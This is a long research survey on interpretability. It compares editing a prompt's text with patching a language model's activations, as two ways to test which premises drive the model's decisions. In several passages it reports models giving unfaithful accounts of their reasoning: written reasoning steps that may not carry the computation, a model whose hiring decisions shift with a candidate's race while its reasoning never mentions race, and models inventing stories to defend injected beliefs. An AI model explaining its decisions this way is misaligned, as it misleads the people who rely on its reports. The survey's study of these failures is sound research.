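CDAS was less effective in earlier layers. At 4,630 sites, the whole state had no reliable positive effect even in its best combination. Directions trained with CDAS still had a reliable effect beyond the whole state's at 3,720 of these sites, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. These effects were usually small. CDAS trains directions to match the source run's output, which is the wrong target for a site that carries only part of the premise's effect. At layer 10, position 7 of the loan model, for example, the whole-state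 patch raises the log odds by 1.3, but matching the source run would require a rise of 2.5. CDAS therefore still favours directions that have more effect than the whole state at that site.

Training the direction to match the site's own effect of 1.3 avoids this, and in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments it brought the learned effects close to those of the whole state. But the investigator has then set the size of the effect in advance, so a match isn't evidence that the direction isolates the premise. Showing that requires a separate test, such as checking whether the patch leaves the model's answers about the applicant's income unchanged.

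## Studies that use both kinds of edit on the same cases

If a patch and a text edit change the same premise, they should affect the model's answer in a similar way. Researchers can test this by making both edits on the same cases. When the results differ, one of the edits may have changed something besides the premise, or the patch may have missed a pathway through which the premise affects the answer.

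### Early comparisons with edited text

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) estimated how much classifiers built on BERT relied on concepts such as gender and race. They trained a second copy of BERT until the concept could no longer be recovered from its activations, while keeping other chosen concepts recoverable, and compared the predictions made with the two copies. To check the estimates, they swapped the names in sentences built from templates. The estimates were fairly close to the effects of these text edits. But retraining is a much less targeted internal edit than a patch, because it changes the network for every input.

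In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the proxy, to reproduce the original model's outputs on both the restaurant reviews in CEBaB and human-edited versions of them. In one version, training also assigned each concept its own part of the proxy's internal state, so that swapping this part between two reviews imitated a text edit. The proxy predicted the effects of edits well, but it had been trained to do so. The result shows that a network can have a separate part for each concept, but it doesn't show that the original model does.

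### A reasoning step, edited in the text and inside the model

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made a closer comparison, in which the premise is a reasoning step that the model itself wrote. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), they gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, lists of facts about made-up names and asked questions that take two to six lookups to answer.

Suppose the facts in a prompt include "The mentor of Bim is Dova" and "The rival of Dova is Keth", and the question is "Who is the rival of Bim's mentor?" The model should write "Dova" as step 1, "Keth" as step 2, and "Keth" as the answer. In a second prompt, Bim's mentor is Sul. Both prompts also include the fact "The rival of Sul is Orn", so if the model uses step 1 to reach its answer, changing that step to "Sul" should change the answer to "Orn".

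- For the text edit, the researchers replace "Dova" with "Sul" in the model's own reasoning, delete everything after it, and let the model continue.
- For the patch, they leave "Dova" in the text. At its tokens, they write in the activations that the model computed at one layer when it wrote "Sul" after reading the second prompt.

Either edit counts as successful only if the model then gives the predicted answer, here "Orn". This is stricter than counting every changed answer, because a patch that merely disrupts the model would rarely produce that name. The researchers used only runs in which the unedited model had answered correctly in the required format, leaving 224 of 250 questions for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one.

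| Edit in Qwen3-4B | Runs that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Text edit of the step | 88.2% |
| Patch of the step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch of the step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch of the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| The step's activations patched in at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |

The text edit and the patch at layer 8 agreed in about 85 percent of the 851 cases in which the researchers could compare them. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the patch did. The text edit's success rate was therefore 11.4 percentage points higher, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

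Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits lead to overestimates of how often a written step carries the computation. They suggest that after a text edit, the model may just be rereading a transcript that has become inconsistent. But if the model rereads "Sul" and looks up Sul's rival, its answer "Orn" depends on the written step, even if it could have reached "Keth" another way.

The patch could also fall short for technical reasons. It changes nothing below the patched layer, so the lower layers still process "Dova" as the model generates the next words. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch covers only part of the name. The new activations come from a run with a different fact in the prompt, so they may conflict with the facts still available to the model.

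The patch on the underlying fact suggests that such problems matter. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat its 83 percent as the maximum that patching could achieve, and this is 5 points below the text edit. Patching the written step at layer 8 reached about 93 percent of that maximum (the paper reports 96). So some of the gap between the two tests is probably due to how patching works rather than how the model reasons.

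The gap was widest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points with two lookups compared with 6.6 with six. For the smaller model, the patch succeeded in 54.8 percent of cases and the text edit in 67.6 percent. The patch's success rate on this model fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six. The researchers infer that the model's written steps stop contributing to its answers as problems get harder.

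The text edits don't clearly support that inference. Their success rate was 9 to 19 points higher than the patch's throughout, so it must have fallen too, from at least 77 percent to at most 49. A weak model may use the edited step but then make a mistake in one of the remaining lookups, in which case either test would count the step as unused.

### A suggestion that acts through punctuation

In the lookup task, both edits target the same few tokens. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, the text edit adds a whole sentence and affects a long response. The prompts come from Scruples, a collection of real-life conflicts with readers' judgements of who was at fault. The model has to say whether the person who wrote the post was in the wrong. In a second version of each prompt, the user adds, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

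The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent in Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The researchers found an acknowledgement of the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from DeepSeek.

Because sampled responses vary even for the same prompt, the researchers put the same response after both prompts and compared the model's next-token probabilities at every position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and defined recovery as the share of this divergence that an internal edit removes.

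To choose where to patch, they trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model's probabilities would match those for the other prompt. The edits that contributed most were often at indentation, line breaks and punctuation, or at the words of the question. They then patched these positions with activations the model had computed for the other prompt. Patching the question and the filler tokens together recovered 16.2 percent in Gemma and 19.3 percent in DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens recovered less, by factors of about 2.3 to 8.1.

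The patches therefore had a real effect in the same direction as the text edit, but most of the text edit's effect remained. These percentages may even make the patches look stronger than they are. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. If a patch moved every log probability the same fraction *f* of the way to its target, then

recovery = 1 − (1 − *f*)²

A recovery of 16.2 percent would correspond to moving about 8 percent of the way, and 19.3 percent to about 10 percent.

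One obvious reason for the shortfall is that the suggestion's tokens appear in only one of the prompts. When the researchers patch activations from the prompt without the suggestion into the run with it, the suggestion stays in place and can still affect every unpatched word of the response. Because the two prompts differ in length, the researchers also can't replace a whole layer and recover the full effect exactly. Low recovery at the chosen tokens is therefore compatible with an effect spread over many positions, and doesn't mean that the model reacts to the suggestion in a way that patching can't affect.

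In ordinary use, the suggestion might change an early word of the reasoning, which then changes the words that follow. Holding the response fixed also prevents this, so the study measures how the prompt affects each next word given the same preceding words, not the suggestion's total effect on the verdict.

The trained network recovered more than the patches did, 47.8 percent in DeepSeek. When the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead of its output probabilities, recovery fell to 20.4 percent in DeepSeek and was negative in Gemma. They conclude that an edit can resemble the other run's activations more closely and still reproduce its behaviour less well. The comparison is not quite even, because they applied the first network at every token, including those in the suggestion, and the second only from the question onward.

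### Names on a résumé and race inside the model

An internal edit can also cancel the effect of a text edit. If changing the name on a résumé leads to a different hiring decision, and that difference disappears when the model's internal record of race is edited to be the same for both names, the decision probably depended on that record. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested hiring decisions this way in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

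Researchers put names that signal race and gender on real résumés and asked models whether to interview the candidate. The prompts told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the name made little difference. The researchers then added the name, location and culture description of a company such as Meta, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference rose from 2 to 11 points. The company text was the same for every candidate, so the effect of a name depended heavily on the rest of the prompt.

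Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description and they had to answer Yes or No directly. The difference disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first. It returned when the prompt also specified the top 10 percent. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly every candidate, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the signalled race or gender changed its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned either. These results come from text edits alone, because outsiders can't edit the activations of commercial models.

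For four open models, Karvonen and Marks added the internal edit. They took the directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios, not from the résumés. For race, the procedure at each layer is:

1. Average the model's activations over the texts about White people, and separately over the texts about Black people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
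3. Measure both averages along *u* and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a résumé, set its activation along *u* to *b* at every token.

For an activation *v*, the last step is

*v*_new = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the averages for the two groups are 3 and 1, so *b* is 2. If one version of a résumé gives an activation of 3.4 along *u* and the other gives 0.8, the edit changes both values to 2. The name stays in the text, and the part of the activation at right angles to *u* stays the same.

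With this edit, the differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The results of the text edits and the internal edits are thus consistent. The names affected the decisions, and most of the effect depended on the directions the researchers had found. Because they edited every layer and every token, the result doesn't show where the model uses this information. They also moved the activations to a midpoint instead of swapping them between candidates, so the experiment shows that removing the difference removes most of the bias, but not that putting one candidate's value into another's résumé would recreate it.

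The researchers measured performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because a damaged model might treat all names alike only because it no longer reads résumés properly. Scores fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the model had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the reduction in bias, at least outside the smallest model. The main results do not include the same edit along random directions, which would show how much of the reduction is specific to race and gender.

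Names signal social class as well as race, so an internal direction obtained by comparing texts with different names can also carry both. Neutralising that direction may remove the model's response to class along with its response to race, so we can't tell from the reduction in bias which of the two the model was responding to.

In a second experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network to each résumé. The college was either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are White (Georgetown or Emory), and they chose pairs in the same cities and of broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions by up to 7.6 points, and the edit again removed most of the difference, although its directions came from other texts. They consider this their best evidence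 that the models infer race from the college, but acknowledge that a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

Earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used DAS to find a subspace for race in two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. According to Karvonen and Marks, removing this subspace reduced bias by only about half, and the subspace worked poorly with other prompt templates. This shows that a direction can stop working when the wording around the premise changes. The two studies differ in models, tasks and methods, so the comparison doesn't establish that averages are generally better than DAS.

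### Information that the model holds but doesn't use

Removing the race signal changed hiring decisions because the models were using it. A model's activations can also contain information that has no effect on its answer, for example along a causally disconnected direction. A simple classifier can often decode such information, so successful decoding doesn't show that the model uses what was decoded.

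Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, compared two versions of Gemma-3-4B, one with only its initial training and one trained further to follow instructions. They wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They then had each model judge the actions and measured how much the log odds of Yes over No differed between the two accounts. Tanyel and Ayvaz also wrote the study of inflated patching effects.

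| | Initial training only | Trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a classifier that decodes the framing | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Average change in log odds, sympathetic minus condemning | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95 percent interval for the change | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |

The framing is almost as easy to decode from the first model as from the second, but only the second model's verdict changes. The first model's near-zero average is not the result of large effects cancelling out, because its narrow interval implies that the changes in individual dilemmas had a standard deviation of only about 0.6, compared with almost 14 in the second.

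For the instruction-trained model, the researchers also patched the whole activation at the last token. At layer 20, copying the activation for the condemning account into the run with the sympathetic one recovered 88.5 percent of the difference in log odds. Copying in the other direction recovered 52.1 percent. They attribute the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn by default, which the first patch reinforces and the second opposes. The text edit and the patch both show that framing matters, but they wouldn't give the same estimate of how much of its effect passes through the last token at layer 20.

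A patch at the last token might carry a finished verdict instead of the framing. To separate the two, Konrad and colleagues found four directions along which the accounts differed, made them perpendicular to the final direction for Yes against No, and removed them at layer 20. This reduced the effect of framing by 82 percent, while removing random sets of four directions reduced it by at most 23 percent. This suggests that the activation at this layer holds more than a preference for the word "Yes". But the model could represent a moral verdict along other directions before converting it into an answer, so the test doesn't rule out that the patch carries one.

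Replacing the output of ten attention heads with its average over all the dilemmas removed 59 percent of the effect. Doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference. The text edit is rather broad, since changing a whole account can also change its emphasis and emotional tone. In a subset of ten dilemmas that held length, style and emotional vocabulary fixed, the average change was still +10.78. Replacing the characters' names in 40 dilemmas left a change of +6.19, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the model recognising the stories.

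The claim that the first model doesn't use the framing rests on the text edits, since the main results include no patches in that model. Two internal effects of the framing might cancel, leaving the verdict unchanged even though the model uses the information. The comparison also doesn't include another premise that changes the first model's answer in the same format, so it is hard to tell whether the model ignores the framing in particular or hardly responds to any change of premise in questions of this kind. Training a patch for a large effect wouldn't show whether the model uses the framing, because DAS can produce an effect through a site that the unpatched model doesn't use.

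*Shingeki no Features*, an earlier account of this work with 40 dilemmas, reports that classifiers could decode the framing with up to 80 percent accuracy after controlling for writing style. However, moving the activations along the average framing direction recovered less than 5 percent of the difference in the verdict. The later whole-state patches recovered far more, so a direction that separates two kinds of prompt may miss most of what the model uses to tell them apart.

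### Moral questions and the word "morally"

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found information that is easy to decode but has only a small effect. To find out whether language models have separate machinery for moral judgment, they used pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, such as greeting or avoiding a party's host. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

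The researchers gave each phrase to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, followed once by "is morally" and once by "is". They scored the answer as the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The text edit replaces one phrase of a pair with the other. The internal edit keeps the worse phrase in the prompt but copies in the output of one attention head from the run with the better phrase.

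For each model, the researchers had already picked ten heads that moved the answer on a different set of moral phrases. These heads did not account for more of the effect on moral pairs than on the others, as they should if they were specific to morality. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other judgments of conduct was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Removing the heads' output weakened the model's preference about as much for manners or prudence as for morals.

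Yet the heads' output also contained information about which kind of standard was at issue. When "morally" was not in the prompt, a classifier identified the standard from this output in 83 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent by guessing. It was equally accurate with the output of ten random heads. The patches show that the original ten heads have much the same function in moral questions and questions of etiquette, though decoding alone might have suggested that they distinguish between the two.

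The models do use some of this information. In eight of the smaller models, removing a direction associated with moral words from the activation at the last token reduced the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by a few percent. In seven of the eight, the reduction was larger for moral pairs than for other pairs. The effect is small compared with how accurately the classifier can decode the category.

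Liga and colleagues also used text edits to test what some internal features respond to. They had used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on moral prompts but not on neutral ones. But the neutral prompts ended in phrases such as "is typically", where the moral ones ended in "is morally". In one set of 91 features from Llama-3.2-1B, swapping these last words gave the following average activations.

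| Content of the prompt | Ending in a neutral word | Ending in "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The features respond mostly to the word "morally". The same was true of all 14 sets that the researchers tested on the new pairs. A phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated the features almost as much as a moral phrase did. By changing one word, the researchers corrected an interpretation based on the model's activations.

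Different directions can also have similar effects on the answer. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers six moral systems in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system has its own direction, but the researchers could substitute one direction for another and still influence the models' moral judgments, though this worked better for some systems than others. So if an investigator decodes "utilitarian" from an activation and then changes the verdict by patching that direction, they can't conclude that the model reached its verdict on utilitarian grounds, because patching another system's direction might have changed the verdict too.

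## What each kind of edit shows about a model's reasons

A text edit shows what a model would decide if the prompt stated a different premise, while an internal edit shows what it would decide if it represented the premise differently but the prompt stayed the same. The results usually agree because the model's representations depend on the prompt, but they can differ even when the investigator makes both edits perfectly.

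### Where the answers come apart

Suppose the loan file mentions the late repayment twice, once in the opening sentence and once in a list of past loans. Changing both mentions to "early" raises the log odds from −1.0 to +1.5. Patching the activation at only the first "late" barely raises them, because the second mention is unchanged. The investigator can patch the second position too, but copies of this information that the model makes in its early layers are harder to include, since nobody can find them by reading the prompt.

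A model may also disbelieve a statement, meaning only that it processes the statement without relying on it. Suppose we change the prompt to "The applicant claims that she repaid her last loan early", and the model still answers No. Either early repayment doesn't matter to the model, or the model isn't relying on the applicant's claim. To find out which, we could copy in activations from a prompt in which the bank confirms the early repayment. If the answer becomes Yes, early repayment does matter to the model, but the applicant's claim wasn't enough to establish it. The patch has to include the activations that mark the repayment as established, because the activation at the word "early" might represent only the claim.

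In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied directions in a model's activations that predict whether a sentence is true. They moved the representation of one sentence along such a direction and measured whether the representation of a related sentence moved along it too. Their results suggest that these directions help carry information from one sentence to the next. An investigator might therefore make the model treat "she repaid early" as true without changing the words. However, the directions also responded to context irrelevant to the sentence's truth, so moving an activation along one may change more than whether the model treats the premise as true.

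The results can also differ because the model has already drawn conclusions from the premise. By layer 10, it may have inferred from the late repayment that the applicant is short of money, and stored this at later positions. A patch at position 7 changes the repayment but leaves that inference in place, while a text edit changes both. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) freezes the later activations when replacing an earlier one, in order to study what each activation stores and not how it helps to build the others. For the loan model, such a patch would show what happens if the repayment was early but the model keeps everything it had inferred from the lateness, which is rarely what people mean when they ask why a model refused a loan.

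### A request overwritten inside the model

An internal edit can contradict text that the model can still read. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, made models act on requests that nobody had typed. For example, the prompt asks for a haiku about a cellphone, but the internal edit comes from a prompt about a quark:

1. Run the model on "Write a haiku about a quark" and record the residual stream at the last few positions of the prompt. In each layer, average over those positions.
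2. Remove a component that Ou estimates to be common to different prompts, leaving a vector specific to the topic.
3. Run the model on "Write a haiku about a cellphone" and add this vector to the residual stream at the last few positions, across a range of layers.
4. Let the model write its reasoning and its haiku without further edits.

This adds to the model's state instead of replacing it, so it is not an interchange intervention. Like one, though, it changes what the model represents without changing the words. Ou tested eight pairs of topics on six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to reason in writing before they answer.

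When Ou had the models quote the request word for word, they named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Four models reliably finished their haikus, and 95 of those 96 haikus were about the injected topic. These rates are for edits tuned to each model, because Ou chose each model's range of layers so that the recorded state would contain the topic.

Two controls suggest that the effect is specific. In the smallest Qwen model, words for the injected topic had an average probability of 0.84 in the answer, compared with 0.05 when the injection came from a different topic. Ou also tried a standard steering vector, the average activation for one topic minus the average for all eight. With this vector, the model never wrote a coherent haiku about the injected topic, and it got stuck repeating itself in 26 of the 32 stronger settings.

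Ou then added warnings to the prompt. The table gives the results for 96 haikus in each condition.

| Warning | Injected topic appears, alone or with the true one | Both topics appear | Only the true topic appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Names the true topic | 97% | 5% | 3% |
| Asks the model to reread the request | 90% | 13% | 4% |
| "Something is off" | 90% | 10% | 4% |

The smallest Qwen model sometimes mentioned both topics and invented an explanation for the conflict. With "quark" in the prompt and "antibiotic" injected, it wrote that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected themselves. Ou found an invented story about the user in 2 of 24 responses after the vague warning, 8 after the instruction to reread, and 11 after the warning that named the true topic. The other responses simply asserted the injected topic. These labels are uncertain, since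 an independent human coder agreed with 21 of the 24 they checked.

To compare the injection with a text edit, Ou wrote the request for the injected topic into the prompt and kept the warning that named the original topic. The model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases, whereas it almost never did after an injection. Ou concludes that an injected request overrides a warning, and a warning overrides a written request. But the written request came before the warning, while the injection came at the end of the prompt. The same written request might also have overridden the warning if it had come after it.

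In the edited runs, the model acted on the injected premise, since the haiku's topic depended on the injected state and hardly at all on the words of the request. The last positions attended two to three times as much to the requested topic as in unedited runs, but when Ou blocked that attention in two models, both still wrote about the injected topic every time. In unedited runs, the same block made both models lose the requested topic every time. If the loan model behaved like this, it could approve the applicant and explain that she had repaid early, which would match the model's internal state but contradict the file.

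It is less clear that the injected state is a premise. Ou interprets it as a belief about the request, which fits the false quotations and the stories about the user. But Ou recorded it at the end of a prompt, where the model is preparing to write, so it may carry a plan to write about quarks. A model with that plan would probably also write "quark" when quoting the request. Ou also tested the same kind of name task as the GPT-2 Small experiments, and an injection made models supply a name that was not in the sentence. That task had no request for the model to be mistaken about, so the injection may simply replace whatever content comes next.

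Asking a yes-or-no question after the injection, such as whether the user had asked about a piece of technology, could help show whether the altered state was a belief or a plan. The study is also a single-author preprint, and a model without reasoning training showed the effect only weakly. Its results support the claim that a model's answer and explanation can both follow an altered state instead of the text, but they are weaker evidence that the altered state was a belief about the request.

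### Three positions on what a claim about reasons requires

Saying that a model refused a loan because of a late repayment does not have to mean that it thinks like a person. The philosopher John Campbell holds that causal mental processes, such as the train of thought behind accepting a job, are unique to humans, according to *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, a review of his 2020 book. The positions below concern the weaker claim that the premise counted for or against the decision.

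One position is that text edits are enough to show a model's reasons. It holds that a claim about reasons is about how decisions respond to information, which a text edit changes, and that it doesn't matter where the model stores that information. Eronen defends a similar view of people in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*. In memory experiments, participants watch a pickpocket in a black hat, later read that the hat was red, and then typically report a red hat. Experimenters can change the belief, and through it the report, without finding the belief in the brain.

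Eronen argues that such beliefs can be genuine causes even if many combinations of brain states can underlie the same belief. The belief may then have a more stable link to behaviour than any one brain state does. The same could be true of a model that represents "repaid late" differently in different prompts, and a text edit would then capture the more stable relationship. Eronen acknowledges the worry that this account might also ascribe beliefs to thermostats and chess computers.

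The best objection is that text edits cannot separate two considerations if the model always infers each from the other, as it might with lateness and hardship. Adding a sentence about her savings helps only if the model relies on that sentence. If it doesn't, the text edit shows that the statement about repayment mattered, but not which consideration lowered the log odds.

Others prefer internal edits. They argue that the model computes its decision from internal states, and that rewording the prompt alters many of these at once, while an investigator who edits them directly can change some and hold others fixed. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, holds that psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered relevant factors, including psychological states. If this account is applied to a model,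 changing its internal states directly seems a natural test.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) argues that models often abandon correct answers when the prompt contains false information, so a new answer after someone edits a reasoning step may show only that the model follows whatever text it has. The paper instead trains the model to unlearn the knowledge behind a step, then checks whether its answer changes. This alters the model's weights, so it is a broader edit than a patch. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) turns the test into a score, the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. If unlearning changes the answer for two of five steps, the score is 0.4.

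The best objection to internal edits is that investigators usually know what an activation represents only from the text that produced it. They say an activation represents "early" because the model computed it on a prompt that contains "early", so the patch can have the same faults as the text edit.

The effect of an internal edit can also change with the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports experiments that moved activations along the same directions with an empty prompt and after a full conversation. The edits shifted answers about consciousness similarly in both settings, but they shifted answers about chakras one way with the empty prompt and the opposite way after the conversation. A "repayment direction" that works in a short prompt might therefore have a different effect in a long loan file.

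Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, discusses Campbell's claim that the interventionist account needs amending before it can apply to psychology, because it requires hard, or "surgical", interventions on the mind. In the loan model, an overwritten record of the repayment no longer responds to the rest of the file, although responding to evidence is part of what makes a consideration a reason.

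A third position is that a claim about a model's reasons needs both kinds of edit. On this view, a premise is a reason only if the model takes it from the text and its decision depends on the resulting state. A text edit tests whether changing the prompt changes the decision, but it doesn't show what the new words conveyed to the model. Patching tests whether the decision depends on a particular state, which the text might not ordinarily produce. In Ou's experiment, for example, the injected states controlled the haikus even though the prompts had not produced those states.

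The best objection to requiring both edits is that it demands too much. Investigators can't patch commercial models whose weights are closed, and people identify each other's reasons without intervening on brains. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, questions whether an inquiry into psychological causes has to be an inquiry into mechanisms at all. Using both edits also doesn't guarantee the right answer, because they can share an error. For example, a name can carry information about class as well as race, and so can an activation direction derived from names.

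How much evidence an investigator needs depends on the claim. A text edit is enough to show that the model would have decided differently if the file had contained different information, which is often what an applicant wants to know. It takes more evidence to show that lateness itself counted against her, rather than hardship or the associations of a word. Varied text edits can support that claim, and so can a patch if other evidence shows what the patched state represents.

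### Four possible results

Each edit can either move the decision or not, so making both edits has four possible outcomes, each with several possible explanations. Here, an edit "moves the decision" if it shifts the log odds clearly more than a control edit, such as a paraphrase or a patch from an unrelated prompt.

| Text edit moves the decision | Patch moves the decision | Possible readings | Further test |
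|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The repayment acts through the patched state; both edits carry something else, such as the associations of "early"; or the patch carries a finished verdict | Patch from prompts that express early repayment in other words, and from prompts with early repayment but a different answer |
| Yes | No | The effect passes through other positions or layers; the new words changed more than the repayment; or the patched state conflicts with its context | Patch more positions together; reword the prompt without changing the repayment |
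| No | Yes | The patch opened a dormant pathway; the model disbelieves the new statement; or two effects of the statement cancel | Patch the whole state at the same site; have the bank confirm the statement; hold one of the two routes fixed |
| No | No | The repayment doesn't matter; another premise is enough for the same answer; or both edits failed to change the premise | Remove the other premise and repeat both edits; ask the model afterwards when she repaid |

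If only the patch changes the decision, as in a few of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's cases, that doesn't necessarily mean the text edit missed a real reason. The patch may have opened a dormant pathway, or the statement may have effects that cancel. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates cancellation with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, which saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

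If "late" has two cancelling effects in the loan model, changing the word doesn't change the output, but patching only one of the resulting states does. Mueller expects such breaks in the causal chain to be common in neural networks because there are usually many routes between two components. An exception is a bottleneck that all the information has to pass through, such as the entire residual stream after a layer.

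### When another premise would have been enough

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In a standard example that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. The problem affects any test, including text edits and patches, that assumes a cause must make a difference to its effect compared with some suitable alternative. Woodward (2007) calls this idea difference-making in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*.

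The example below again uses the applicant who repaid late and also has an unpaid credit card debt. Its log odds are invented, and the applicant's income is 40,000.

| Repayment | Unpaid debt | Log odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | yes | −1.6 | No |
| early | yes | −1.4 | No |
| late | no | −1.0 | No |
| early | no | +1.5 | Yes |

Compared with the first row, changing the repayment raises the log odds by 0.2 and removing the debt raises them by 0.6, but neither edit alone changes the answer. Making both edits raises the log odds by 3.1 and changes the answer to Yes. An investigator who tried only one edit at a time would find no premise that changes the decision, and might wrongly conclude that the model refused her for a third reason.

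Adding either a late repayment or a debt to the approved application in the last row changes the answer to No, so both premises can now be found with single edits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about components inside a network. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, removing one doesn't change the output while the other remains, but restoring one to a run that lacks both does. If the output requires both components, the pattern is reversed. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, by removing a suspected cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent.

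Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since a file with ten premises has 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, in which the investigator keeps the most effective edit and then looks for the next one to add. This search can fail when premises are fully redundant, because no single edit has an effect to guide the first choice.

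These tests show that either premise would have been enough for a refusal, but not whether the model relied on both in the original run. It may have relied on the late repayment alone, and on the debt only when the investigator changed the repayment. Philosophers call this preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later.

The test for self-repair can help distinguish the two possibilities if the investigator patches the repayment state while holding the components that respond to the debt at their base values. If the log odds then rise sharply, that would point to preemption. If they stay low, the debt alone was probably already enough in the original run. In 2024, Mueller knew of examples of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination. He notes that when several components contribute to the same effect,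 their contributions usually add up, so changing any one of them should at least move the log odds.
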